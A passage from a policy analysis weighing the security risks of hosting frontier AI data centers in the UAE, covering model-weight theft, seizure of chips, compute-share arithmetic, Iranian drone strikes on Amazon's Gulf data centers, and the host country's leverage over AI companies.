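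A thief needs only one copy, so the added risk also depends on how well the company protects the model everywhere else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 50 percent chance of getting a model from the American sites that already hold it. The company then adds one more site, where the chance of theft is 4 percent in Texas or 10 percent in Abu Dhabi. The new site changes the outcome only if the thieves fail everywhere else. Choosing Abu Dhabi therefore raises the total risk by half of the six-point difference, or 3 points. If the American sites were much safer, with a 5 percent risk between them, the same choice would add 5.7 points. In general the added risk is

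(1 − *h*) × (*a* − *t*),

where *h* is the risk at the existing sites and *a* and *t* are the risks at the new site in Abu Dhabi or Texas. (This assumes that the risks are independent, and it counts a theft by the UAE as no better or worse than one by China.)

The case against Abu Dhabi therefore gets stronger as security at home improves, because once the labs are secure, a weak site abroad could become the easiest place to steal from. Aschenbrenner quoted an expert who thought that even after a crash program by private companies, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single-digit percentages. On that estimate, *h* is above one half today.

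A government might accept 3 extra points of risk for an ordinary chatbot, but not for a model that could determine the balance of power.

A new, closely watched data center would arguably be safer than a lab's own offices. Thiergart noted in 2025 that some researchers still had model weights on their laptops. This is a good reason to worry about security at the labs, but it doesn't make a data center in Abu Dhabi safer than an equally well-designed one in Texas.

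A spy would also want the labs' unpublished methods, which Aschenbrenner in 2024 thought were arguably more urgent to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of this know-how can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Most of it is in the heads and computers of researchers in California. A data center in Abu Dhabi that only runs finished models would reveal much less of it, so the choice of site has little effect on the risk that these methods are stolen.

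### Why an inference-only site still holds the weights

The launch announcement on Mohamed bin Zayed's official website promised "low latency inferencing" from Stargate UAE. Even if a company limited the site to inference as a safety measure, the site would still need a copy of the weights to run the model. Methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted are far too slow for a large model.

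A big inference site would hold many copies of a model's weights. Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in racks of 72. If one rack runs one copy of a model, 100,000 chips can run almost 1,400 copies. The operator has to protect every copy because a thief needs only one.

Inference sites are in one respect harder to protect than training sites, because they have to stay connected to the internet to serve customers. Engineers can cut off a training cluster, at least in principle. Thiergart listed it as an open question whether labs could serve customers at all under SL5. Limits on outgoing data are also less useful at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips generated 500 words a second, at six bytes a word, the site would legitimately send out 3 terabytes in less than three hours. A thief could hide a stolen model in that traffic much more easily than in the output of a small research cluster.

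Restricting which models go to the site would do more good. Customers can already use a publicly released model, so stealing its weights gives a thief only free use, freedom from monitoring, and the ability to remove the safety training. The most dangerous models are often those that companies keep for internal use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the examples of versions without safeguards and versions with extra training in hacking. If these models stay in America, a theft in Abu Dhabi would do less harm.

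Aschenbrenner doubted that this separation would last. He expected companies to have far more chips for inference than for training, and to feel overwhelming pressure to use the inference chips for automated AI research once their models were good enough. They would then have to run their best internal models wherever those chips were. He worried that companies would protect inference clusters much less well than training clusters, and wanted the same security for both.

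### Which models are in the UAE now

Some valuable weights are probably in the UAE already. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was using its chips there to provide advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, though it didn't name the versions. Microsoft had fewer chips there than press reports suggested. Its total was equivalent to 21,500 A100s, an old Nvidia model, but some were newer chips that each count as more than one A100.

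Microsoft's licenses for these chips came with security conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that meeting cybersecurity and physical security demands had helped win approval. Under the July 2026 rule, Microsoft no longer needs a license for new chips, so those conditions won't automatically apply to them.

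No lab is publicly known to serve its strongest model from the UAE, but no published rule forbids it. OpenAI's policy comes closest to such a rule. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" and promises a risk evaluation before each deployment. It also lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as a guiding principle. However, the policy doesn't mention the UAE, set a capability limit, or commit OpenAI to publishing its evaluation results, so outsiders might not learn whether OpenAI considers its best model too dangerous to deploy in Abu Dhabi.

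The US government could impose such a limit itself. According to the think tank CFR, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, because of national security concerns that the department didn't define. That order applied to users, but a similar one for data centers could keep the most valuable weights out of the Gulf while letting the UAE have the chips, the buildings and the older models.

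## Seizing the chips

A host government that can't copy a model's weights can still send police into the data center and keep the machines. Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that if 25 percent of compute capacity were in Middle Eastern dictatorships and the rulers seized it, everyone else would have only three times as much as they did, which he considered too small a lead.

### The arithmetic

If a host seizes a share *f* of the world's compute, the rest of the world has

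(1 − *f*) / *f*

times as much as the host. A seizure of 25 percent gives Aschenbrenner's 3 to 1.

His example leaves out China, although he worried that a Gulf host would help it. If a rival already has a share *c* and also gets the use of the seized chips, the ratio becomes

(1 − *f* − *c*) / (*f* + *c*).

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a value for *c*. It estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States.

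| Share seized | Everyone else against the host | Everyone else against the host and China |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 to 1 |
| 2% | 49 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 25% | 3 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

A 2 percent seizure hardly changes the balance with China, while a 25 percent seizure removes most of the American lead.

These ratios overstate the owners' advantage because they treat all the remaining chips as if one side controlled them. Five competing American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of the world's total is outside the leading AI labs. A government that put all its seized chips into one project might match the largest project at any single American lab, even where the table shows a ratio of 9 to 1. Washington could respond by pooling the companies' chips, but that would take time.

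Patel asked why the ratio should matter at all. If a certain number of AI researchers, say 100 million, is enough to set off an intelligence explosion, a host either has the chips to run them or doesn't. Aschenbrenner replied that 33 million extremely smart scientists might be enough to build new biological weapons. A large American lead, which is what counts in a race, offers less protection against this danger, because building a weapon depends on how many AI scientists the host can run. By his figures, a host with 1 percent of the world's compute could still run about a million of them, provided it also had the weights.

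### The UAE's share of world compute

In the latest count, Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, probably as of late 2025. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. If this growth continues, it will reach about 56 million at the end of 2026 and 186 million in early 2028.

Nobody has published a reliable total for AI chips in the UAE. Microsoft's chips there in November 2025 were equivalent to 21,500 A100s, or about 7,000 H100s. G42's 35,000 authorized GB300s would add about 88,000 H100-equivalents if all of them have arrived. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes another Emirati company's chips, which might add 40,000, though some of them may be in a new American data center. Together these would total roughly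 135,000 H100-equivalents.

| Stage | H100-equivalents | Relative to the late-2025 world total | Projected share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips probably delivered so far | 135,000 | 0.8% | 0.2% at the end of 2026 |
| First 200 MW of the campus | 253,000 | 1.5% | 0.4% at the end of 2026 |
| First 1 GW | 2 million | 12% | 1.1% in early 2028 |
| Full 5 GW | 10 million | 59% | 5.4% in early 2028, if G42 could finish by then |

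The campus figures come from Epoch AI, and the last row is its figure for the first gigawatt multiplied by five. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's working compute as zero, although its latest satellite image of the site was a year old.

The projected shares depend heavily on how fast the world total grows. If it only doubles each year, the first gigawatt will be 3 percent of it in early 2028, and a full campus would be 15 percent. Adding China's 10 percent brings the ratio back to 3 to 1. So Aschenbrenner's number is possible, but it would require a finished campus, slower growth elsewhere and a host that sides with China.

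Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* implies a share far below his 25 percent. It expects all countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11 percent of the world's compute at the end of the decade. If they divide it in proportion to the gigawatt-scale projects that the forecast lists, the UAE will have 2.3 percent and Saudi Arabia 1.6 percent. If someone seized all the compute in both countries, the rest of the world would still have about 24 times as much. His 25 percent seems more plausible if the planned 5 GW campus is compared with the roughly 20 GW of AI compute that the AI Futures Project's estimates imply for the start of 2026, but that comparison leaves out what other countries are building.

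Some published figures for the UAE's computing capacity are far too high. UAE Preferred's *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025) credits the country with 23.1 million H100-equivalents from 188,000 chips. That is more than Stanford HAI's count for the whole world, and each chip would have to be as powerful as more than 120 H100s. The figure probably includes capacity that companies had only announced.

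The campus looks larger when compared with individual American sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is about a fifth the size of New Carlisle. The full gigawatt would nearly match New Carlisle's current capacity, but Epoch AI projects that Microsoft will have 2,263 MW at one site in Wisconsin by 2028. Only the full 5 GW would be larger than anything Epoch AI tracks in the United States. Epoch AI's figures cover computing equipment alone. If the 5 GW includes cooling and other overheads, the computers will get perhaps 3.6 to 4.2 GW, which would still make the campus the largest.

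Even a small share of the world's compute would be a large gain for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. That puts China's total at around 2 million, the same as the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, though China will have much more by 2028. By the same estimate, smugglers have already brought in more than twice as much compute as China could get by seizing the first 200 MW.

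### How fast a seized stock loses value

A host that seizes chips probably gets no more from Nvidia, so its supply stays the same while everyone else's grows. If the total keeps growing at its recent rate of 3.3 times a year, a share *f* shrinks to *f*/3.3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. A host that seized 25 percent would hold 7.6 percent after one year and 2.3 percent after two. Everyone else combined would go from having 3 times as much as the host to about 12 times as much after one year and 43 times after two.

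The decline is slower with Chinese help, because China keeps getting its own chips. If China's share stays at 10 percent, the ratio is 1.9 to 1 at the seizure, 4.7 to 1 a year later and 7.1 to 1 after two years.

This protects the owners only if the decisive events take longer than a year or two, and Aschenbrenner expected them to be quicker. It also depends on a continuing supply of new chips. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If China attacked Taiwan, few new chips might arrive for years, and the seized chips would then remain nearly as large a share of the world's total. A Gulf ruler might also be most tempted to change sides during such a war, when this protection could fail.

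### What the host would have

The Americans running the cluster would try to erase the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, before they lost control of the building. If they succeeded, the host would have the chips but no leading model to run on them. It could then run a publicly released model or a stolen one, or train its own.

A host that seized the chips would find it hard to train its own models. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the UAE "on its own is not competitive", because it had money but no leading lab, and money doesn't easily turn into progress. He also relied on export controls, which BIS has since lifted for G42 and the Emirati government. His assessment weakens his own claim that a host could seize the chips and build AGI itself. A host working with China is more plausible, since China has strong AI researchers and is short of chips, and this makes the second formula more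 important.

The host would also lose OpenAI's and Oracle's engineers. That would probably delay it by weeks or months but not stop it, because G42 already runs Nvidia clusters and could hire people. Spare parts would be a similar problem. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the servers failed every year, the host could strip them for parts and still have about 90 percent of the cluster after a year. The existing software would keep working, but without updates it would become less secure and slower than competitors' software.

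Losing new chips would hurt much more, and China couldn't replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

### Turning inference chips to training

When Aschenbrenner said that inference is hard to tell from training, he was claiming both that a host could use an inference cluster for training and that outsiders might not notice. Once the host has seized the cluster, it no longer needs to hide the training, so only the first claim matters.

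The evidence on hardware supports his argument. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major labs now train models with 8-bit arithmetic, which is also widely used for inference, so the same chips suit both. Some companies make chips specifically for fast inference, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that these are settling into niche uses while Nvidia, which supplies Stargate UAE, keeps the general market.

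An inference site may lack the fast links between racks that a large training run needs, and the host would have trouble buying them after a seizure. However, companies are getting better at training across separate sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as the leading examples.

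Training methods have also moved in the direction Aschenbrenner expected. In 2024, most training was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs have since added much more reinforcement learning, especially to teach models to reason and write code. Generating the model's attempts at tasks usually takes most of the computing, and it can be done far from the chips that adjust the weights because the sites only need to exchange the attempts, their scores and an occasional new copy of the model.

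So he was largely right about reinforcement learning but less so about pretraining, in which all the chips constantly exchange data. An inspector who could see a cluster's internal traffic would probably recognize a large pretraining run. Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot, although a busy cluster with few outside customers would be suspicious. G42's system for tracking workloads could help, as long as G42 kept it running.

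Washington could in principle allow only specialized inference chips in the Gulf. That would make it harder for a host country to build AGI, but it would do little to stop the country from running AGI with stolen weights.

### Remote disabling and location checks

An owner that could switch off its chips from abroad would have much less to fear from a seizure. No public evidence shows that anyone can do this to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and argued against adding any because hackers could use them. An operator can lock its own software remotely, but a host that controls the building can wipe the machines and install something else.

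Some researchers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless their maker renews a digital license every few weeks or months. A seized cluster would then work normally only until its license expired. The published US–UAE terms do not require such chips. The UAE would have good reason to resist them, because Washington could also use them to shut down Emirati ministries' AI services during a dispute.

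Location checks are closer to adoption. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research center, favors a system in which servers at known locations exchange signals with a chip. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. CSET also recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It thinks the system would be affordable and help investigators find smugglers, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

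The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly questioned whether this would work, calling the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

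The bill may also require less than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. The department could accept "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, and an operator that knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the quoted bill text supports both complaints. The bill's prospects improved on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), when Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip-control bills that supporters want in the annual defense package.

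After a seizure, location checks would be useful mainly if the host tried to ship the chips to China. But shipping 100,000 chips would mean moving about 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a ton. The host could instead let Chinese engineers use the cluster over the internet.

### States that took foreign property

Governments have often taken over foreign companies' property, and the owners have usually responded by withdrawing staff and supplies, with varying results. After Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, British technicians left, a boycott kept buyers away, and exports collapsed. Most of the foreign pilots also walked out when Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal company in 1956, but Egypt recruited others and kept ships moving.

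In a more recent case that is closer to a data center, Russia let its airlines keep about 400 leased foreign aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, after Western sanctions in 2022. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support, but the airlines kept most of the planes flying by buying parts through other countries and stripping some aircraft to repair others. This suggests that cutting off parts alone wouldn't quickly disable a seized cluster. However, a cluster can fall far behind newer ones within two years, much sooner than an airliner, which is still useful after ten.

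Democracies also take control of foreign-owned companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. The case counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner's exception for allies, although the Dutch didn't seize a strategic technology for their own use. It also suggests that deterrence can work, because the Dutch backed down when China controlled something they needed.

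Abu Dhabi's record is fairly mild. In the 1970s, when several oil states took over their industries completely, it negotiated a 60 percent share of its main concessions and left foreign companies with 40 percent. A ruler who wanted more control of the campus might similarly press for a larger share of the chips without seizing them by force.

He might not have to take anyone's property. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. If so, a "seizure" would mean that G42 kept machines it had paid for and stopped OpenAI from using them. G42 would be breaking a contract, and perhaps the conditions on its chips, but that is easier to justify in public than expropriation, and Washington might find it harder to agree on a severe response.

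### What the UAE would lose

The UAE would still risk a great deal. It has over $1 trillion invested in the United States and is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, according to the Commerce Department notice quoted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Those investments are worth about 26 times the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first gigawatt. Washington could freeze many of them, as it froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022.

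The UAE also depends on American protection. The Straits Times reports that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war with Iran. If the UAE seized the cluster, American forces would be close enough to intervene.

A ruler who seized 1 percent of the world's compute would lose far more than he gained. Aschenbrenner could answer that no financial loss would deter a ruler who expected AGI to determine who holds power. But such a ruler would also need the model weights, and a 1 percent share would leave him far behind in any AGI race. Seizing the cluster would make sense only if he wanted it for something that didn't require winning, such as a weapon, or believed that American protection was about to end anyway.

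The temptation to seize the chips would be greater if the 5 GW campus were finished, leading models were running on it, and a war had stopped chip production in Taiwan. The United States has the most control over the first two conditions, since it can limit how many chips go to Abu Dhabi and which models run there. But it gave up the first of those limits in July 2026, when BIS let approved buyers import chips without a cap.

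## Military attack on data centers in the Gulf

Aschenbrenner argued against Gulf sites because of what the host might do with a cluster, and didn't mention that a third country might destroy one. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. By September, the company had given up on recovering some of the data in them.

### The strikes on Amazon

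The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data center reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

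The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. About 60 AWS services in the region failed or slowed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones" with separate buildings and power supplies, so that one accident shouldn't disable more than one zone. This works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones at once, but an enemy can aim at several. In the UAE the strikes disabled most of two zones out of three. In Bahrain the first strike affected one zone, and the loss of a second in April took the whole region offline. (A networking company's status page, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026),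 recorded trouble in a second Bahrain zone by 24 March, so there may have been an earlier, shorter disruption.)

Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew steadily longer. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces the company's notices, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* help to date them:

| Date in 2026 | Amazon's outlook |
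|---|---|
| 2 March | Power would return in Bahrain in "many hours", later "at least a day" |
| 3 March | Recovery in both countries would be "prolonged" |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations would take "several months" |
| 15 September | Some data in both countries was beyond recovery, and neither region had a reopening date |

According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), customers permanently lost everything they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved or had backups elsewhere. Amazon is still working on the other two UAE zones and has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

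Fighting resumed in July, and on the 21st Iranian media announced that IRGC cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for months. Some later articles repeat the claim as fact.

### The threat to the Abu Dhabi campus

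In the spring the IRGC also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". The list included Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On 3 April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of the campus, as Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) describes. He threatened the campus with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

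Iran was trying to protect its own power plants with this conditional threat against something the Americans valued. A large American cluster within Iranian range is therefore a liability even if nobody attacks it, because Washington has to consider it when choosing targets in Iran. There is no public evidence that the video changed any American decision.

A ceasefire followed within days, and nobody has reported a hit on the campus. The lack of reports would be stronger evidence that the campus wasn't hit if the UAE had a free press. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. The danger persisted into November, when the IRGC said it had targeted an American radar in Bahrain, according to Al-Monitor's *What Nvidia fallout means for Middle East tech plans*.

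### How companies and insurers responded

Amazon asked customers to move their work out of the affected regions and suspended the relevant billing. It says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. In a CNN article reprinted by Egypt Independent, Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said he was as optimistic as ever about the region's long-term prospects, but the company declined to discuss whether the war had affected its plans.

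Emirati officials began redesigning the campus. Besides spreading it across the country, they were considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. Some buildings might go underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or completion dates. They would presumably raise costs and delay the later phases, weakening the case for building in the Gulf, which rests largely on cheap power and speed.

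OpenAI had not signed a lease at the campus by mid-September, 16 months after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The company had planned to take a fifth of the campus's 5 GW. The war is an obvious possible reason for the delay, but the two sides could also be disagreeing over price or security terms. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

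Nvidia executive Ruth Berry was more definite, saying in October that the company's AI plans in the region "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Her statement is good evidence that Gulf buyers still want chips, but weak evidence that the sites are safe, because Nvidia gets paid for the chips and the owner bears the risk of losing them. Berry also spoke before the turmoil at Nvidia in November, which Hancock thinks may complicate the Gulf's plans.

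Regional analysts mostly agreed with her. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Iran had tried to make investors hesitate and failed. This seems right about Gulf governments, which have few other plans for an economy after oil. American tenants have more choices, and a signed lease would be better evidence of their confidence than a statement.

Insurance is a further obstacle. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate war cover or bear the risk. Amazon's notices don't mention insurance, and there is little public information on what insurers now charge to cover data centers in the Gulf.

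By a rough calculation, even a small risk of war would cancel the benefit of cheaper electricity. If power in Abu Dhabi costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour less than in Texas, a 1 GW cluster running all year would save about $260 million on the 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours it uses. That is 0.7 percent of Epoch AI's $37.9 billion cost estimate for the first gigawatt. The expected loss is therefore greater than the saving if the chance of losing the whole cluster is more than 0.7 percent a year, or about once in 140 years. If an attack would destroy only a fifth of the cluster, the threshold is 3.5 percent a year, or about once in 29 years.

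Amazon opened its UAE region in 2022, and Iran hit it about four years later. One war is too little evidence to estimate how often such attacks will happen, but an investor would find it hard to be sure that they will happen less than once every 29 years. The calculation leaves out how soon capacity is available, and a company that can't get a gigawatt anywhere else for two years might accept a much higher risk.

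### What an attack on an AI cluster would do

Iran hit ordinary cloud data centers, not a frontier AI cluster. An attack on a frontier cluster would cause different losses, but the weak points are similar because both kinds of facility stop working without power and cooling, and much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors or on roofs.

Amazon's customers lost data that existed nowhere else. An AI company would keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, so an attack wouldn't destroy the model. During training, engineers regularly save the model's state and could resume from the last copy if they had another cluster to use. The main loss would be the hardware, which is worth far more per building in an AI cluster than in an ordinary cloud data center.

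A large training run is also more fragile than inference. If a drone destroyed a fifth of the chips in an inference cluster, the rest could keep serving users. The same damage would halt a training run whose chips all depend on one another, at least until engineers reconfigured it. Spreading the campus across the country would therefore protect inference better than training.

Destroying a data center would harm the balance of power much less than the host seizing it, because nobody would gain the chips. If China had 10 percent of the world's compute and someone destroyed another 25 percent, everyone else would still have 6.5 times as much as China, compared with 1.9 times if a host seized that share and sided with China. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be only about 1 percent of the projected world total in early 2028, so losing it would be a financial disaster for the owners but would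 hardly affect a race with China.

The sites' vulnerability slightly weakens the argument about seizure. American missiles can also reach any cluster that Iranian drones can reach, so Washington could destroy one that a hostile ruler had seized. It would be reluctant to bomb a partner's territory, but a ruler who wanted the chips for a decisive project would have to consider the possibility.

### Abu Dhabi compared with Texas

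Aschenbrenner told Patel that a rival would have reason to strike American clusters too. He forecasts that AGI will decide the balance of power. If he is right, a country about to lose the race has a strong motive to destroy the winner's data centers, wherever they are.

However, far more attackers could strike a data center in Abu Dhabi than one in Texas. Abu Dhabi is roughly 250 km from the Iranian coast, within range of cheap drones as well as missiles. Armed groups can also reach it, as the Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran, did in January 2022, when they killed three people there with drones and missiles. Texas is about 12,000 km from Iran. Only a few countries, above all Russia and China, have missiles that can reach it, and an attack on American soil would risk nuclear retaliation.

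American data centers are also vulnerable to attack. The UAE has Patriot and THAAD batteries, American systems that shoot down missiles, while a typical data center in Texas has no air defense. Attackers might also use small drones instead of missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy bombers thousands of kilometers from the front. Foreign agents could try the same against a data center in Texas, where the cooling equipment would be an easy target.

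Texas is far safer than Abu Dhabi from an Iranian attack, but its advantage against a Chinese attack is smaller and depends mainly on deterrence. In the crisis Aschenbrenner imagined, with China about to lose a race for AGI, deterrence would be under more strain than at any time since the Cold War. A US site would still be the better choice, because China could also strike Abu Dhabi, with less risk to itself.

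The danger of attack supports his conclusion about the Gulf, but for a reason unrelated to autocracy. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul and Chinese missiles can reach Japan, yet he was content to have South Korea and Japan as partners. A rule based on exposure to attack would favor Canada or Portugal over South Korea.

### How the war helped the UAE in Washington

The war also gave the UAE a chance to prove its value. Soon after the war began, Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials asked the White House for better access to chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. The UAE's first advanced chips under the partnership arrived on 8 May, according to *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid,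 2026). The July rule, which cited Emirati help against Iran, then removed the limits on how many more the UAE could import.

The United States therefore relaxed its controls a little over four months after the strikes showed that Gulf data centers were within Iran's reach. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data center secure. He is right that these are separate questions. The UAE's dependence on American protection makes it less likely to betray American companies, but the same partnership gives Iran more reason to attack the UAE, which puts the data centers there at greater risk.

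### Whether the United States would have to defend the campus

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States is partly responsible for the danger because it turned investment in Gulf data centers into a loyalty test and then used the sites for both military and civilian purposes. The IRGC's stated reason for attacking Amazon fits this account, though Iran also had an interest in making its attack on a civilian company look lawful. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a legitimate target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Moving the Emirati military's data to separate sites, as officials are considering, would make it harder to argue that the main campus is such a target.

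The United States has no mutual defense treaty with the UAE. Being a Major Defense Partner brings the UAE closer cooperation but doesn't commit the United States to defend it, and the published AI terms don't mention defending the campus. Still, a president could face pressure to respond to an attack because of the American staff and tens of billions of dollars of equipment there. The 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centers can't show how strong that pressure would be, because the United States was already at war with Iran.

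Earlier cases suggest that ownership matters. In 2019 drones and missiles badly damaged Saudi Arabia's state-owned oil plant at Abqaiq. The US blamed Iran and sent troops and air defenses, but didn't retaliate with strikes. In 1987, by contrast, Kuwait put 11 of its oil tankers under the American flag to protect them from Iran. The US Navy escorted them, and in April 1988 it destroyed several Iranian ships and oil platforms after an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate.

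G42's plan to become an American company looks a little like Kuwait's decision to put its oil tankers under the American flag in the 1980s. The data centers would still be within range of the same missiles, but an attack on them would be an attack on American property. American ownership might deter Iran in peacetime, but it didn't protect Amazon's data centers during the war. It could also commit the United States to defending a site that it has never formally promised to defend.

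## Leverage without theft or seizure

Aschenbrenner thought that even if the UAE never stole a model or seized a chip, hosting the clusters there would put AGI "at unsavory dictator's whims". He told Patel in an interview that Gulf rulers would get "seats at the AGI table". Supporters of the partnership describe the Gulf's goal in nearly the same words. Soliman writes that the Gulf is betting on AI partly to secure "a prime seat at the table".

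Neither man defines the seat, but it has to mean more than using AI, because Aschenbrenner was content for the UAE to buy AI products and run last-generation models. He objected to giving its rulers a say in how Americans develop AGI and who gets it.

The UAE could get such a say in three ways. As the host, it can threaten to interrupt a cluster's power or suspend its permits. As an investor and customer, it can offer or withhold money. It can also trade access to its deals and capital for political favors in Washington. Only the first way requires the cluster to be in Abu Dhabi.

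### What a threat to cut the power is worth

A company might have a tenth of its compute in Abu Dhabi and need a year to replace it. An Emirati official could then hint that the power supply may become unreliable unless the company does the government a favor, such as giving ministries early access to its next model or lobbying against tighter export rules.

If the company has no spare capacity elsewhere, it stands to lose a tenth of its compute for a year, which is about five weeks of its total output. More generally, the most it should give up to avoid the interruption is

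*V* × (*s* − *r*) × *T*,

where *V* is what all its compute earns in a year, *s* is the share in Abu Dhabi, *r* is the spare capacity it has elsewhere (as a share of its total), and *T* is the replacement time in years. If *r* is as large as *s*, the threat is worth nothing. For an invented company whose compute earns $50 billion a year, with a tenth of it in Abu Dhabi, the formula gives:

| Time to replace the lost compute | No spare capacity | 5% spare | 10% spare |
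|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.25 billion | $0.6 billion | 0 |
| 1 year | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 |
| 2 years | $10 billion | $5 billion | 0 |

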